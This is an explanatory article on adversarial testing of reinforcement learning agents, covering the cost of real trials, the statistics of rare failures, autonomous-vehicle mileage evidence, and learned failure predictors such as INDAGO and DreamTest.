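# Adversarial testing of reinforcement learning policies: spending costly real-world trials on the hardest situations

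## What does testing a learned policy involve, and why are real trials expensive?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the next action based on sensor readings. The policy and the body or software it controls together make up an agent, such as a walking robot or a self-driving car.

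Adversarial testing checks such an agent before anyone relies on it. The tester looks for the situations in which the agent is most likely to fail and tries it in those, rather than in a random sample of the situations it will meet. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, worked out how to do this for agents whose failures are rare but serious. One of its two test cases, a humanoid robot that must not fall over, is a good example for introducing the terms.

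The humanoid exists only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. At each step, the policy receives 67 numbers describing the joints and limbs and sends back commands to the joints. During training, the policy earned more reward the higher it kept the humanoid's head. Each trial starts the humanoid in some standing pose and runs the policy for up to 1,000 steps. If the head drops below 0.7 metres, the humanoid has fallen and the trial is a failure. Otherwise the trial is a success, even if the humanoid staggers and recovers.

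The initial condition is everything about a trial that the tester can set beforehand. For the simulated humanoid, it is the starting pose. With a physical robot, it might also include the floor surface or the load the robot carries. In the second test case, a simulated racing car, the initial condition is the shape of the track, and a failure is any collision with a wall. The operating distribution, P_X, describes how often each initial condition occurs in the agent's intended use. The failure probability p is the chance that a trial fails when its initial condition is drawn from P_X. It therefore depends on the intended use as well as the policy, so the same humanoid will have a different p on carpet than on polished stone.

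### What the tester sets and what nobody sets

Uesato and colleagues write the outcome of a trial as c(x, Z), which equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Here x is the initial condition. Z stands for all the remaining randomness, such as sensor noise, small differences in timing and any element of chance in the policy's own choices. The tester neither sets Z nor observes it. A given x therefore has no fixed outcome, only a chance of failing:

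f*(x) = the probability that c(x, Z) = 1

and p is the average of f*(x) over starts drawn from P_X.

Suppose the failure probability f*(x) is 0.3 for a pose that leans too far back. The humanoid survives three trials from that pose with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so about a third of testers who ran three trials would conclude that the pose was safe.

Z matters more on some machines than on others. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, had a small home-built arm carry a cube between a table and a tray. When the arm failed to place the cube and immediately tried again, it succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as its overall rate of 28 out of 47. The cube may have shifted a little between attempts, so Z may not explain all of the difference in outcomes. By contrast, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist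 Robot Policies*, saw so little variation between repeats of the same set-up that they treated it as negligible.

The line between x and Z also depends on how carefully the tester keeps records. For *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of 2,518 trials on low-cost arms, operators moved the objects between trials but did not record their positions. Nobody can now work out which positions caused the failures, so for predicting failures, position is effectively part of Z, even though the operators controlled it.

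### What a real trial costs

Most of the published figures come from robot arms working at tables, and many of the arms' policies were trained by imitating human demonstrations rather than from reward. The training method makes little difference to how expensive a real trial is, because an arm takes as long to reach for a cube either way.

A trial takes roughly a minute of machine time. In *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with a standardised physical test station, 180 trials took 202 minutes including scene resets, or about 67 seconds each. Liao and colleagues also needed roughly a minute per trial. Failures can take longer than successes. In Telrandhe and Sharma's first session, successful attempts lasted 18 to 40 seconds, while failing ones could last until the limit of about 48 seconds. The 5 failures in 11 attempts took up 56% of the running time. With a humanoid, failures can be shorter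 than successes because a fall ends the trial.

Real trials also take up a person's time. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes the normal arrangement, in which someone supervises the robot throughout the test, resets the scene after each trial and decides whether the robot succeeded. It cites the evaluation of OpenVLA, a model that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions, which took more than 2,500 trials and more than 100 hours of labour, or roughly two and a half minutes of human time per trial. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), operator time grew roughly linearly with the number of trials. Laboratories can share robots or open them to remote users, but *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) points out that this increases the number of trials per day without lowering the cost of each one, because a person is still needed.

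Trials can take much less human time in easy settings. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, one operator looked after three test cells, each with under $500 of hardware, and spent about 10 seconds of active work per trial, though that figure was estimated afterwards and excludes time spent watching. Zhou and colleagues trained one model to reset the scene and another to judge success from images. Their system ran about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions. They put the human time at 3 minutes, compared with about 16 hours by hand, though setting up each new task first took one to three hours of human effort. In a close check of 50 trials, the automatic judge had wrongly recorded three as successes. That error rate matters little for ranking mediocre policies, but it matters a good deal when the tester is looking for failures.

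Wear costs money and also changes the experiment. After about eight hours of continuous running, the *AutoEval* arm's motors overheated and its scores began to drift, so the team now pauses it for 20 minutes every six hours. Some test objects in *ArmnetBench v0.1*, including a carton and a strip of velcro, wore out during the tests, which may have made later trials easier or harder than earlier ones.

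For a humanoid robot, the largest cost of a real trial is probably the damage from a failure. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a 42 kg robot fall without protection. One or two dynamic falls, such as a sideways slip, cracked its housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed or broke actuators, and the robot needed repairs before testing could continue. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SafeFall* that the exposed cameras and laser scanners on such robots are worth thousands of dollars. According to *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a commercial robot that breaks a single part, such as a wrist, has to stop work until it is repaired. With padding, the robot that Wang and colleagues tested went through more than thirty consecutive falls without visible damage.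 Public roads can't be padded in the same way, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* that most studies of automated driving use simulators because real-world tests are expensive.

Harm differs from the other items because it occurs only when the agent fails. The expected cost of a trial from x is the running cost plus f*(x) times the cost of a failure, so a tester who seeks out hard situations breaks more robots per hour. However, finding the first failure involves exactly one failure under any method, so choosing trials better saves only the uneventful trials before it. If repairs after a fall take a month, the saving is real but smaller than the trial counts suggest.

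### What a simulated trial or a prediction costs

Uesato and colleagues ran 8 million simulated humanoid trials in 231 days of processor time, or about 2.5 seconds each. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), which used simulation to generate training data for a robot arm, reports generating 2,000 simulated episodes in about two hours on one current graphics processor, or 3.6 seconds each, while every real demonstration took about 48 seconds of human time. Simulated trials also need no supervision, break no equipment, and can be split across a hundred processors to finish in a hundredth of the time.

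Evaluating a small neural network once takes far less time than running a simulated trial. Meng and colleagues run one on board a humanoid to detect when a fall has become unavoidable, and each evaluation takes under half a millisecond. Their network monitors a moving robot rather than rating starting poses, but a network that rates starting poses can be just as small. The one Uesato and colleagues used for driving had four layers of 32 units. In one minute of real robot time, a tester could instead run about 24 simulated trials on a single processor, or 120,000 network evaluations.

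### The cost sum

The rationale for adversarial testing rests on that disproportion. Uesato and colleagues start from the observation that running the agent in the real world, or having people supervise it, usually dominates the cost of evaluation. A self-driving car needs both a vehicle and a test driver. Computation is cheap by comparison, so the tester should use it to "screen out situations that are unlikely to be problematic" and keep the real trials for the most difficult ones. Written as a sum:

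total cost = (situations screened × cost of screening one) + (real trials × cost of one trial) + cost of building the screen

Suppose an agent fails in one trial out of 10,000 and each trial takes one minute. Random testing, which draws starts from P_X and counts failures, requires no screening, but it needs 10,000 trials on average to find the first failure. That is about 167 hours, or a week of running day and night. If a screen can pick out a group of situations in which one trial in 20 fails, finding the first failure takes 20 trials on average, or 20 minutes, plus the time spent screening.

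A group of situations with a failure rate of one in 20 can make up at most one five-hundredth of the operating distribution, since otherwise it would contain more failures than the agent's overall rate of one in 10,000 allows. To collect 20 members of the group, the tester must therefore screen at least 20 × 500 = 10,000 situations. The tester still considers as many situations as before, but runs real trials on only 20 of them.

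| Method | Screening | Real trials | Average time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | none | 10,000 | 167 hours |
| Learned predictor, 0.5 ms per situation | 10,000 situations in 5 seconds | 20 | about 20 minutes |
| Simulator, 2.5 s per situation | 10,000 situations in about 7 processor-hours | 20 | about 7 hours 20 minutes on one processor, 25 minutes on a hundred |

The table makes both screens look better than they are, because it leaves out the work of building them and assumes that no failures lie outside the chosen group. If half of the failures lie outside it, the amount of screening doubles, which adds five seconds for the predictor. Choosing the group badly adds much more time. If only one in 200 trials in the chosen group fails, the real trials take over three hours.

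Building the screen can easily become the largest part of the total effort. On the simulated humanoid, Uesato and colleagues expected random testing to take 77 hours to find a failure. With a learned predictor choosing the starting conditions, the search took 6 minutes, after 70 minutes spent training the predictor. The whole process was still about 61 times faster, but training took up nearly all of the time. These trials were simulated, so the result supports the arithmetic but doesn't test it on a machine that needs resetting and repair.

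Preparation adds less to the expense of each test the more often the tester can reuse it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends spreading one-time costs over all the robots and tasks that share them. A tester can reuse a simulator for many later versions of a policy, but a predictor fitted to one policy's failures may not work after retraining, which can change the situations where the policy fails.

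By the same calculation, screening for a first failure is worthwhile when the agent is already good enough that ordinary testing finds no failures. The best policy in *ArmnetBench v0.1* completed its tasks cleanly in only 47.6% of trials. Ordinary testing of that policy would produce a failure in about two minutes, so screening would save little time.

### What "adversarial" means

The adversary in Uesato and colleagues' work is the procedure that chooses x. It picks the situation that looks worst from among those that could come up anyway. It cannot choose inputs from outside the distribution on which the agent trained, alter the sensor readings or control Z. In much of machine learning, by contrast, an adversarial input is one that somebody has tampered with, such as a photograph with a faint pattern added so that a classifier mislabels it. Other researchers have attacked reinforcement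 learning agents similarly, by corrupting their observations.

They applied this restriction in both test cases. The humanoid's starting poses came from recordings of a separately trained agent, and the team discarded every recording that ended in a fall so that no trial would begin from a hopeless position. For the car, they rejected any track that crossed itself. Its training tracks had included sharper bends than those in the tests, but the adversary still found test tracks where the car crashed.

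Because the adversary can only choose situations from the operating distribution P_X, a developer cannot dismiss a failure as something that would never happen in use. But the tests also miss any situation that P_X leaves out. If nobody thought to include wet floors, the adversary will never try one, however good its predictor is.

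## How many ordinary trials does it take to detect a rare failure?

If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, random testing takes 1/p trials on average to find the first failure. This average is a poor basis for planning a test, because failures come irregularly, so many testers who run 1/p trials will see none. Testers need to know how likely an unsafe agent is to complete the test without failing.

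### The chance of a clean result

If a trial's initial condition comes from the operating distribution, P_X, the trial succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the trials are also independent of one another, the chance that all n of them succeed is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p when p is small. The chance of seeing no failures then depends only on np, the expected number of failures. That chance is 37% with one expected failure, 13.5% with two, and 5% with three.

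The last of these gives a rule of thumb. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, np must equal ln 20, or 2.996, so

n ≈ 3/p

Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n. This means that if the failure probability were 3/n or higher, at most one such test in twenty would have no failures. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. If one failure occurs, claiming with the same confidence that the failure probability is below p takes about 4.7/p trials, and with two failures it takes about 6.3/p.

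All of this assumes that p stays the same throughout the test. That assumption failed within a day for the robot arm whose scores drifted as its motors overheated.

Uesato and colleagues tested five humanoid agents, and the median agent failed once in 110,000 trials. A tester would need about 330,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once. Training had used fewer than 300,000 trials, about 275,000 by the researchers' estimate. A test as long as the training would have missed the failure about 8% of the time for the median agent, and about 22% of the time for the most reliable agent, which failed once in 180,000 trials.

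Few developers test for as long as they train. A tester who stopped after 10,000 trials would have a 91% chance of seeing no failures on the typical humanoid. The tester could then claim only that it fails less than once in about 3,300 trials, which is 33 times the real failure rate. At one minute per trial, the full 330,000 trials would take a physical robot 229 days of nonstop running, and it would fall three times on average.

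Random testing worked much better for the simulated racing car. The median driving agent crashed once in 1,000 trials, so 3,000 trials were enough to detect a crash, which is roughly 1% of the number used to train the agent. Whether testing takes more trials than training depends on how rare the failure is, and the humanoid's failures were about a hundred times rarer.

### Measuring the failure probability

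One failure is enough to detect a problem, but measuring the failure probability p accurately takes many more. In n trials, the number of failures typically varies by about √(np) around its expected value of np, so the relative error in the estimate of p is about 1/√(np). That error is about 50% with four expected failures and about 10% with a hundred.

Uesato and colleagues found that estimating the true p to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 510,000 random trials for the humanoid and 11,000 for the driving task. A simple calculation roughly reproduces the humanoid figure. With about 4.7/p trials, one failure gives an estimate of p/4.7, which is too low, while two failures give p/2.4, which is within a factor of three. The tester therefore needs a 95% chance of at least two failures, which takes about 4.7/p trials, or about 520,000 for the humanoid.

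At such small counts, extra trials can make the estimate less reliable. With just under 6/p trials, the estimate has about a 2% chance of missing the target range. With just over 6/p, two failures no longer give an estimate high enough to fall within the range, so the chance of missing it rises to about 6%.

| Aim | Trials needed | Humanoid | Time at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure, on average | 1/p | 110,000 | 76 days |
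| 95% chance of at least one failure | 3/p | 330,000 | 229 days |
| p to within a factor of three, 95% of the time | 4.7/p | 520,000 | 1 year |
| p to within 20%, 95% of the time | 96/p | 10.6 million | 20 years |

Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million random trials of the humanoid to get an accurate value of p, which they used to check their other estimates. At about 2.5 seconds each, the trials took more than a year and a half of processor time. Nobody could run that many on a physical robot. Choosing between agents by random testing is also hard, because 36 of 50 saved versions of the humanoid tied at zero failures.

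### Why an average score hides the problem

Developers usually judge a reinforcement learning agent by its average reward over a set of test trials. Suppose agent A earns 1 point per trial and never fails. Agent B earns 1.01 points per trial but fails once in 10,000 trials, and each failure loses 100,000 points. Agent B's true average is about −9 points per trial, so agent A is the better choice.

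In a test of 1,000 trials, agent B has a 90% chance of showing no failures, in which case it scores 1.01 and beats agent A. In nearly all of the remaining tests, it fails once and scores about −99. The measured average is therefore almost never close to the true average of −9.

The usual guarantee that a sample average is accurate comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Let J be the true average loss, Ĵ the average loss in n test trials, and a the largest loss a single trial can produce, with losses starting from zero. Then

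probability that J ≥ Ĵ + ε is at most exp(−2nε²/a²)

To keep the chance of underestimating the loss by ε or more below δ, it is enough to run

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

trials. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the tester can get within 0.1 with 95% confidence using 150 trials. This is why ordinary test sets work well for tasks such as image classification, where no single mistake counts for more than any other. But n grows with the square of a. If the worst loss is 100 instead of 1, the requirement rises to 1.5 million trials. If it is 100 million, the requirement grows by a factor of 10^16.

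Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic here because it uses only the size of the worst loss, not how rarely it occurs. If a failure has loss a and probability p, the standard error of the average loss over n trials is roughly a√(p/n). When p is about 1/a, the number of trials needed for a fixed error grows in proportion to a, rather than a². When a is 100 million, that still means hundreds of millions of trials or more, though far fewer than the 10^16 from Hoeffding's inequality.

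### How far would a self-driving car have to drive?

Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should release the car only if it causes fewer than one such accident per 100 million miles. They say the company needs at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident of this. By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence requires 300 million test miles without such an accident.

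*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to real accident rates. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its autonomous cars had no higher death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

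The 275 million miles assume a perfect record. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars were only 5% safer.

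Less serious outcomes are more common, so they take fewer miles to measure. Reported injuries occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, and a company could show that it matches that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. Showing that its injury rate is 20% lower would take 161 million miles.

At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios.

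### What fleets had driven by 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, roughly nine times the pace of the 100 cars Kalra and Paddock imagined. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a French news report from September 2026, says the fleet has more than 4,000 cars.

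This mileage is now enough to settle questions about injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been involved in about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, while its cars were involved in about three. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is probably at least 85%, provided the human figure is right. For crashes causing any injury, Waymo reports 82% fewer, or about 180 where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Proving a reduction this large takes far fewer miles than the 161 million Kalra and Paddock gave for a 20% improvement.

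The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The figures varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so the same comparison is not possible for them.

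Driving more miles will not remove the remaining uncertainty about human crash rates. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known exactly and warned that the number of miles actually needed would be higher. Sampling error in the human rate makes little difference. In an example with 34 airbag crashes over 71 million Waymo miles, Waymo found that increasing the human sample beyond 100 million miles barely changed the result. Reporting is a bigger problem. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo has to adjust the human injury rate upward. IIHS researchers had to judge individually which of 736 incidents involving automated vehicles a person would have reported, and they kept 22%.

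Deaths are still too rare to measure. The human benchmark has barely changed overall since Kalra and Paddock wrote. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. At the end of June, Waymo's total was within 4 million miles, or about a week's driving, of the 275 million mark.

However, the requirement of 275 million miles applies only to a record without deaths. *Data*, a 2026 Arizona news report, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so this death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and any others would raise it further. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, since it includes motorways and rural roads,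 while Waymo's figures cover city streets. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to report deaths separately.

### Evidence that arrives after release

Waymo's cars drove all of these miles without a human driver, mostly while carrying paying passengers or travelling between rides. If the cars had been dangerous, members of the public would have been hurt before the mileage revealed it. Waymo therefore uses the mileage to check its safety process after release, and decides whether new software is ready in other ways, including simulation and a formal safety argument.

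The software also changes while the miles accumulate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that driving ordinary miles is a form of random testing, and that the standard calculations assume a constant failure rate and independent events. A software update or a change in where the cars drive can break the first assumption. Zhao and colleagues still consider the calculations a useful approximation. In May 2026, according to *Data*, Waymo paused its motorway service to improve how the cars handled construction sites. Its 271 million miles on city streets provide little evidence about that problem before or after the fix.

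Waymo combines the results from all its software versions because, it says, separating them would leave too little data for each. Suppose one version stays in use for three months and covers 50 million miles. Human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes over that distance, so a serious decline in safety would show up in the injury figures. But 50 million miles without a death would only show that the death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. The developer would also learn this only after three months of public use.

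A developer can draw stronger conclusions from the same number of miles by using earlier evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe Bayesian methods, which start with a degree of belief based on design checks and previous tests and update it as results come in. The researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, considers this more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's approach, since nobody would build a car without taking precautions first. However, the researcher adds that strong claims remain hard to prove.

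As a simplified example, suppose a new car either never causes a death or causes them at the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A developer who starts 90% sure that the car is safe becomes 95% sure after about 69 million miles without a death. One who starts 50% sure needs 270 million miles, almost exactly as many as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Most of the reduction in miles comes from the evidence gathered before the car went on the road.

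## How can a tester predict which situations are hard?

A failure predictor is a model f that estimates f*(x), the chance that a trial from initial condition x fails, without running the agent. A reliable agent fails too rarely for a tester to build one the obvious way, by running the finished agent from many initial conditions and training a classifier to tell the failures from the successes. If the classifier needs 300 failures to learn from, a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 trials would take about 33 million trials to produce them. A tester who could run that many trials would hardly need a predictor, because random testing would already have found the failures and measured how often they happen.

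Uesato and colleagues get around this by learning from agents that fail more often, which they call the continuation approach. Training a policy by reinforcement learning already produces such agents, because every earlier version of the policy is worse than a good final one. Their failures also require no extra trials, because they happened during training.

### The continuation approach, step by step

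1. Keep the training log. For each training trial, it needs the initial condition, the outcome, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.
2. Drop the earliest phase, when the agent fails almost everywhere. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 200,000 trials for the humanoid, out of about 275,000, and the last 150,000 for the racing car.
3. Label each remaining trial 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded.
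4. Add two numbers to the description of each initial condition: the training stage as a fraction of the whole, and the noise as a fraction of its maximum.
5. Fit a classifier that outputs a probability of failure. Training penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to the outcome that occurred.
6. To score a new situation, enter its initial condition together with the training stage and noise level of the agent under test.

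The noise comes from training, when many algorithms randomly change the agent's actions so that it tries things it would not otherwise do. For the humanoid, the team ran several copies of the agent at once, some with no noise and some with a lot. The noisy copies presumably fall more often and so supply more examples, but some of those falls have little to do with the starting pose. If the classifier receives the noise level as an input, it can learn to distinguish falls caused by noise from those caused by the pose.

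Even with this help, the humanoid log contained few failures by good agents, so the team used a classifier suited to scarce examples. It finds the 32 logged trials most similar to the new one and weights each by its similarity. The prediction is then

(b + total weight of the similar trials that failed) / (2b + total weight of all 32)

where b is a small constant that the classifier learns. Suppose b is 0.01. A pose with 32 very close matches, all successes, scores about 0.0003. A pose unlike anything in the log has weights near zero, so it scores about 0.5. The classifier therefore treats unfamiliar poses as risky, and the tester is more likely to try them.

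### Why weaker agents are useful teachers

A simplified case shows why failures by a bad agent can help predict those of a good one. Suppose the failure probability splits into two factors:

f*(x, agent) = g(x) × h(agent)

Here g depends only on the situation and measures how hard it is, while h depends only on the agent and measures how fragile it is. The numbers in the table are invented and scaled so that g averages 1 over the operating distribution and h is the agent's overall failure probability.

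| Starting pose | g(x) | Early agent, h = 1 in 100 | Final agent, h = 1 in 100,000 | Prediction for the final agent with h ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Leaning far back | 20 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |

For both agents, leaning far back is 200 times as dangerous as standing upright, so the classifier would learn the same g from either agent's failures. But the early agent fails 1,000 times as often. If learning g takes 500 failures, it would take 50,000 trials with the early agent and 50 million with the final agent.

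Learning h for the final agent is still difficult, because that agent has rarely failed. The last column shows what happens if every prediction from the classifier is ten times too high. The order of the poses stays the same, so a tester who picks the pose with the highest score makes the same choice. The error also cancels out when the tester uses the scores to decide how often to sample each pose, since only the ratios between scores matter.

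The training stage predicts h poorly. Across the 50 saved versions of the humanoid, reliability rose and fell during training instead of improving steadily. Uesato and colleagues ran their failure searches on the version that looked most reliable, which was not always the last.

The same example shows why the classifier's training data has to exclude the earliest trials. If an agent falls in half of all trials, a pose 20 times harder than average would need a failure probability of 10, which is impossible. In practice, the agent fails nearly every time on all the hard poses, so the classifier can't learn to rank them from the log.

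This split is only approximate for real agents. A later version of an agent may have learned to recover from leaning back but not from standing on one leg, which changes g. A neural network that takes the training stage as an input can learn such changes, but only if the log contains enough failures from late in training, which are scarce.

### What has to carry over from earlier agents

The approach assumes that the final agent's failures are related to those of its predecessors. Suppose early versions of a humanoid fall because they lean too far, and training fixes this. The final version falls only when its quick corrections build up into a wobble, which the slower early versions never produced. The log contains no falls like these, so the predictor may give low scores to the poses that cause them. A search may still find a different kind of failure, but an estimate of the overall failure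 probability will probably be too low.

The assumption does not require the same starts to keep failing. Uesato and colleagues tried the simpler method of rerunning the final agent from every start that had caused a failure in training. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old failures recurred, although the agent still fell from other poses. The racing car had no relevant failures to replay. Its training tracks had sharper bends, so fewer than 20 of them could have come from the operating distribution, and the car had not crashed on any of those. Testing with predictors trained on the same logs still found failures in every agent, so the predictors must have learned something more general than a list of bad starts.

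### INDAGO: a classifier on three tasks

Software engineers later took up the idea. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) built INDAGO, a tool that trains a small neural network on logged initial conditions and their outcomes. They tested it on three simulated tasks. In Parking, a car must reach a chosen space without hitting parked vehicles. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot must walk for 300 steps without falling. In Driving, a car must follow a winding road using camera images.

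INDAGO does not give the classifier the training stage or the noise level, so its predictions reflect a mix of all the agents in the log. Biagiola and Tonella acknowledge that some logged failures may come from the noise rather than the situation. They chose how much of the early log to drop by trying several cut-offs and comparing the resulting classifiers. The best cut-off was 50% for Parking, 30% for Driving and 10% for Humanoid. A later cut-off leaves fewer failures, but they are more relevant. The logs had few failures to begin with, and dropping the first 30% of each left between 194 and 270 per task.

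The classifiers were mediocre by ordinary standards. On Parking, the policy failed in 24% of the held-out situations that the classifier flagged (precision), and the classifier flagged only 17% of all the failures (recall). The figures were similar for Driving, at 25% and 12%, and better for Humanoid, at 62% and 48%. Biagiola and Tonella favoured precision because someone searching for failures doesn't need to find most of them, as long as the policy often fails in the flagged situations.

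Each method then chose 100 situations per task for the final agent to try. Random testing found about one failure on each task. Uesato and colleagues' method, which picks the highest-scoring situations from a large random sample, found 13 on Parking, 1 on Humanoid and 5 on Driving. INDAGO instead alters old failures bit by bit to raise the predicted chance of failure, and its most productive version found 27, 4 and 42 on the same tasks. Biagiola and Tonella conclude that failures during training help predict those of the final agent. After extra training on the failures found, the agents learned to handle them, so the classifier had not simply picked out impossible situations.

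Replaying old failures again gave mixed results, producing 31 failures on Parking, more than INDAGO, but 13 on Driving and only one on Humanoid. The replayed failures and INDAGO's new ones tended to be of different kinds, so Biagiola and Tonella recommend using both methods.

They also tried learning from near misses to get around the shortage of failures. For each logged trial, they recorded how close the agent came to failing, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the road, and trained a model to predict that number. This let the model learn from successful trials too. They tested it on agents trained in easier conditions, where the Parking and Driving logs held only 17 and 13 usable failures. The near-miss model found 10 failures on Driving and 12 on Humanoid, while the pass-or-fail classifier found 3 on each. On Parking, both found 3. The near-miss score there was the length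 of the trial, which can be long merely because the car starts far from its space. Someone who knows the task has to choose a good measure of closeness, and for some failures there may not be one.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) builds on INDAGO, using its original prediction models but searching for situations that are both likely to make the policy fail and different from those already chosen. It reports up to 83% more distinct failures than INDAGO on Driving and 40% more on Parking.

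### DreamTest: imagining the whole trial

All of these predictors map the initial condition directly to an outcome and ignore the steps in between, although the training log usually records them. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses those records to build a world model, a neural network that predicts a trial step by step. This makes much better use of a log with few failures. A log with 132 failures gives a classifier only 132 examples of failure, but the world model learns how the car moves and how the agent steers from every step of every trial, including the successful ones.

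To score a situation, DreamTest turns the initial condition into a starting state inside the model. At each step it predicts the agent's next action, updates the state and estimates two things: the probability that the trial ends at this step, and the probability that the outcome would be a failure if it did. It also feeds the initial condition back in at every step, so that the shape of a bend is still available when the imagined car gets there. The score for one imagined trial is

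s = sum over all steps of (chance that the trial ends at this step) × (predicted chance of failure at this step)

Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that an imagined car's trial ends at a sharp bend, and a 90% chance that a trial ending there is a crash. Otherwise the car reaches the finish, where the predicted chance of failure is 5%. The score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.56. Because the model is partly random, DreamTest runs it several times from the same start and averages the scores.

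While scoring, DreamTest uses an imitation of the agent learned from the actions in the log, without running the simulator or the real policy. The log includes actions by earlier versions of the agent, so this imitation also depends on the continuation assumption. Xu and colleagues suggest that future work use the real policy instead.

### How well DreamTest predicts failures

Xu and colleagues used the same three tasks, but called the driving task DonkeyCar, after its simulator. They compared DreamTest with five predictors that use only the initial condition, including INDAGO's classifier and near-miss model.

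The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. A tester ranks all the situations by score and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of situations so far that fail, and recall is the share of all failures found so far. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the failure rate, which on Parking is about 0.026.

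| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the log | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Area, DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| Area, best rival | 0.074 | 0.178 | 0.263 |
| Is the difference in area significant? | yes | no (p = 0.074) | yes |
| New failures in 50 tests, DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| New failures in 50 tests, best rival | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Is the difference in failures significant? | yes (p = 0.019) | no (p = 0.10) | yes (p = 0.005) |

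On Parking, DreamTest's area is six times that of a random ranking and twice that of the next best predictor, INDAGO's classifier. But averaged over the ranking, about five in six of the situations DreamTest flags are still false alarms. The near-miss model did worse than the plain classifier on all three tasks, so its advantage in Biagiola and Tonella's test may be limited to logs with very few failures.

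Xu and colleagues also tried five sets of situations outside the range of the training data, such as parking spaces the agent had never been sent to and roads with more bends. DreamTest had the largest area on all five. The margin was widest for cars starting from unfamiliar positions (0.203 against 0.083), but it was small and not significant for unseen parking spaces (0.067 against 0.058).

In the lower half of the table, each method chose 50 situations for the agent to try. A failure counts as new if its initial condition does not match that of a logged failure to four decimal places, so a slightly altered copy of an old failure still counts as new. Random testing found fewer than one new failure on Parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four on Humanoid.

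These figures are each predictor's best results, obtained by averaging ten copies of the model and using whichever of three search methods worked best for the task. A tester with a new agent will not know in advance which search method suits it, and that choice made as much difference as the choice of predictor. On Parking, DreamTest found 14.5 new failures by altering old ones step by step but only 6.6 by picking the top scores from a random sample. With a genetic algorithm, which creates new situations from old failures, it found 10.1, slightly fewer than the 11.2 that INDAGO's classifier found. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest found 36.8 failures on average with the same algorithm, but 33 of those were exact copies of logged ones.

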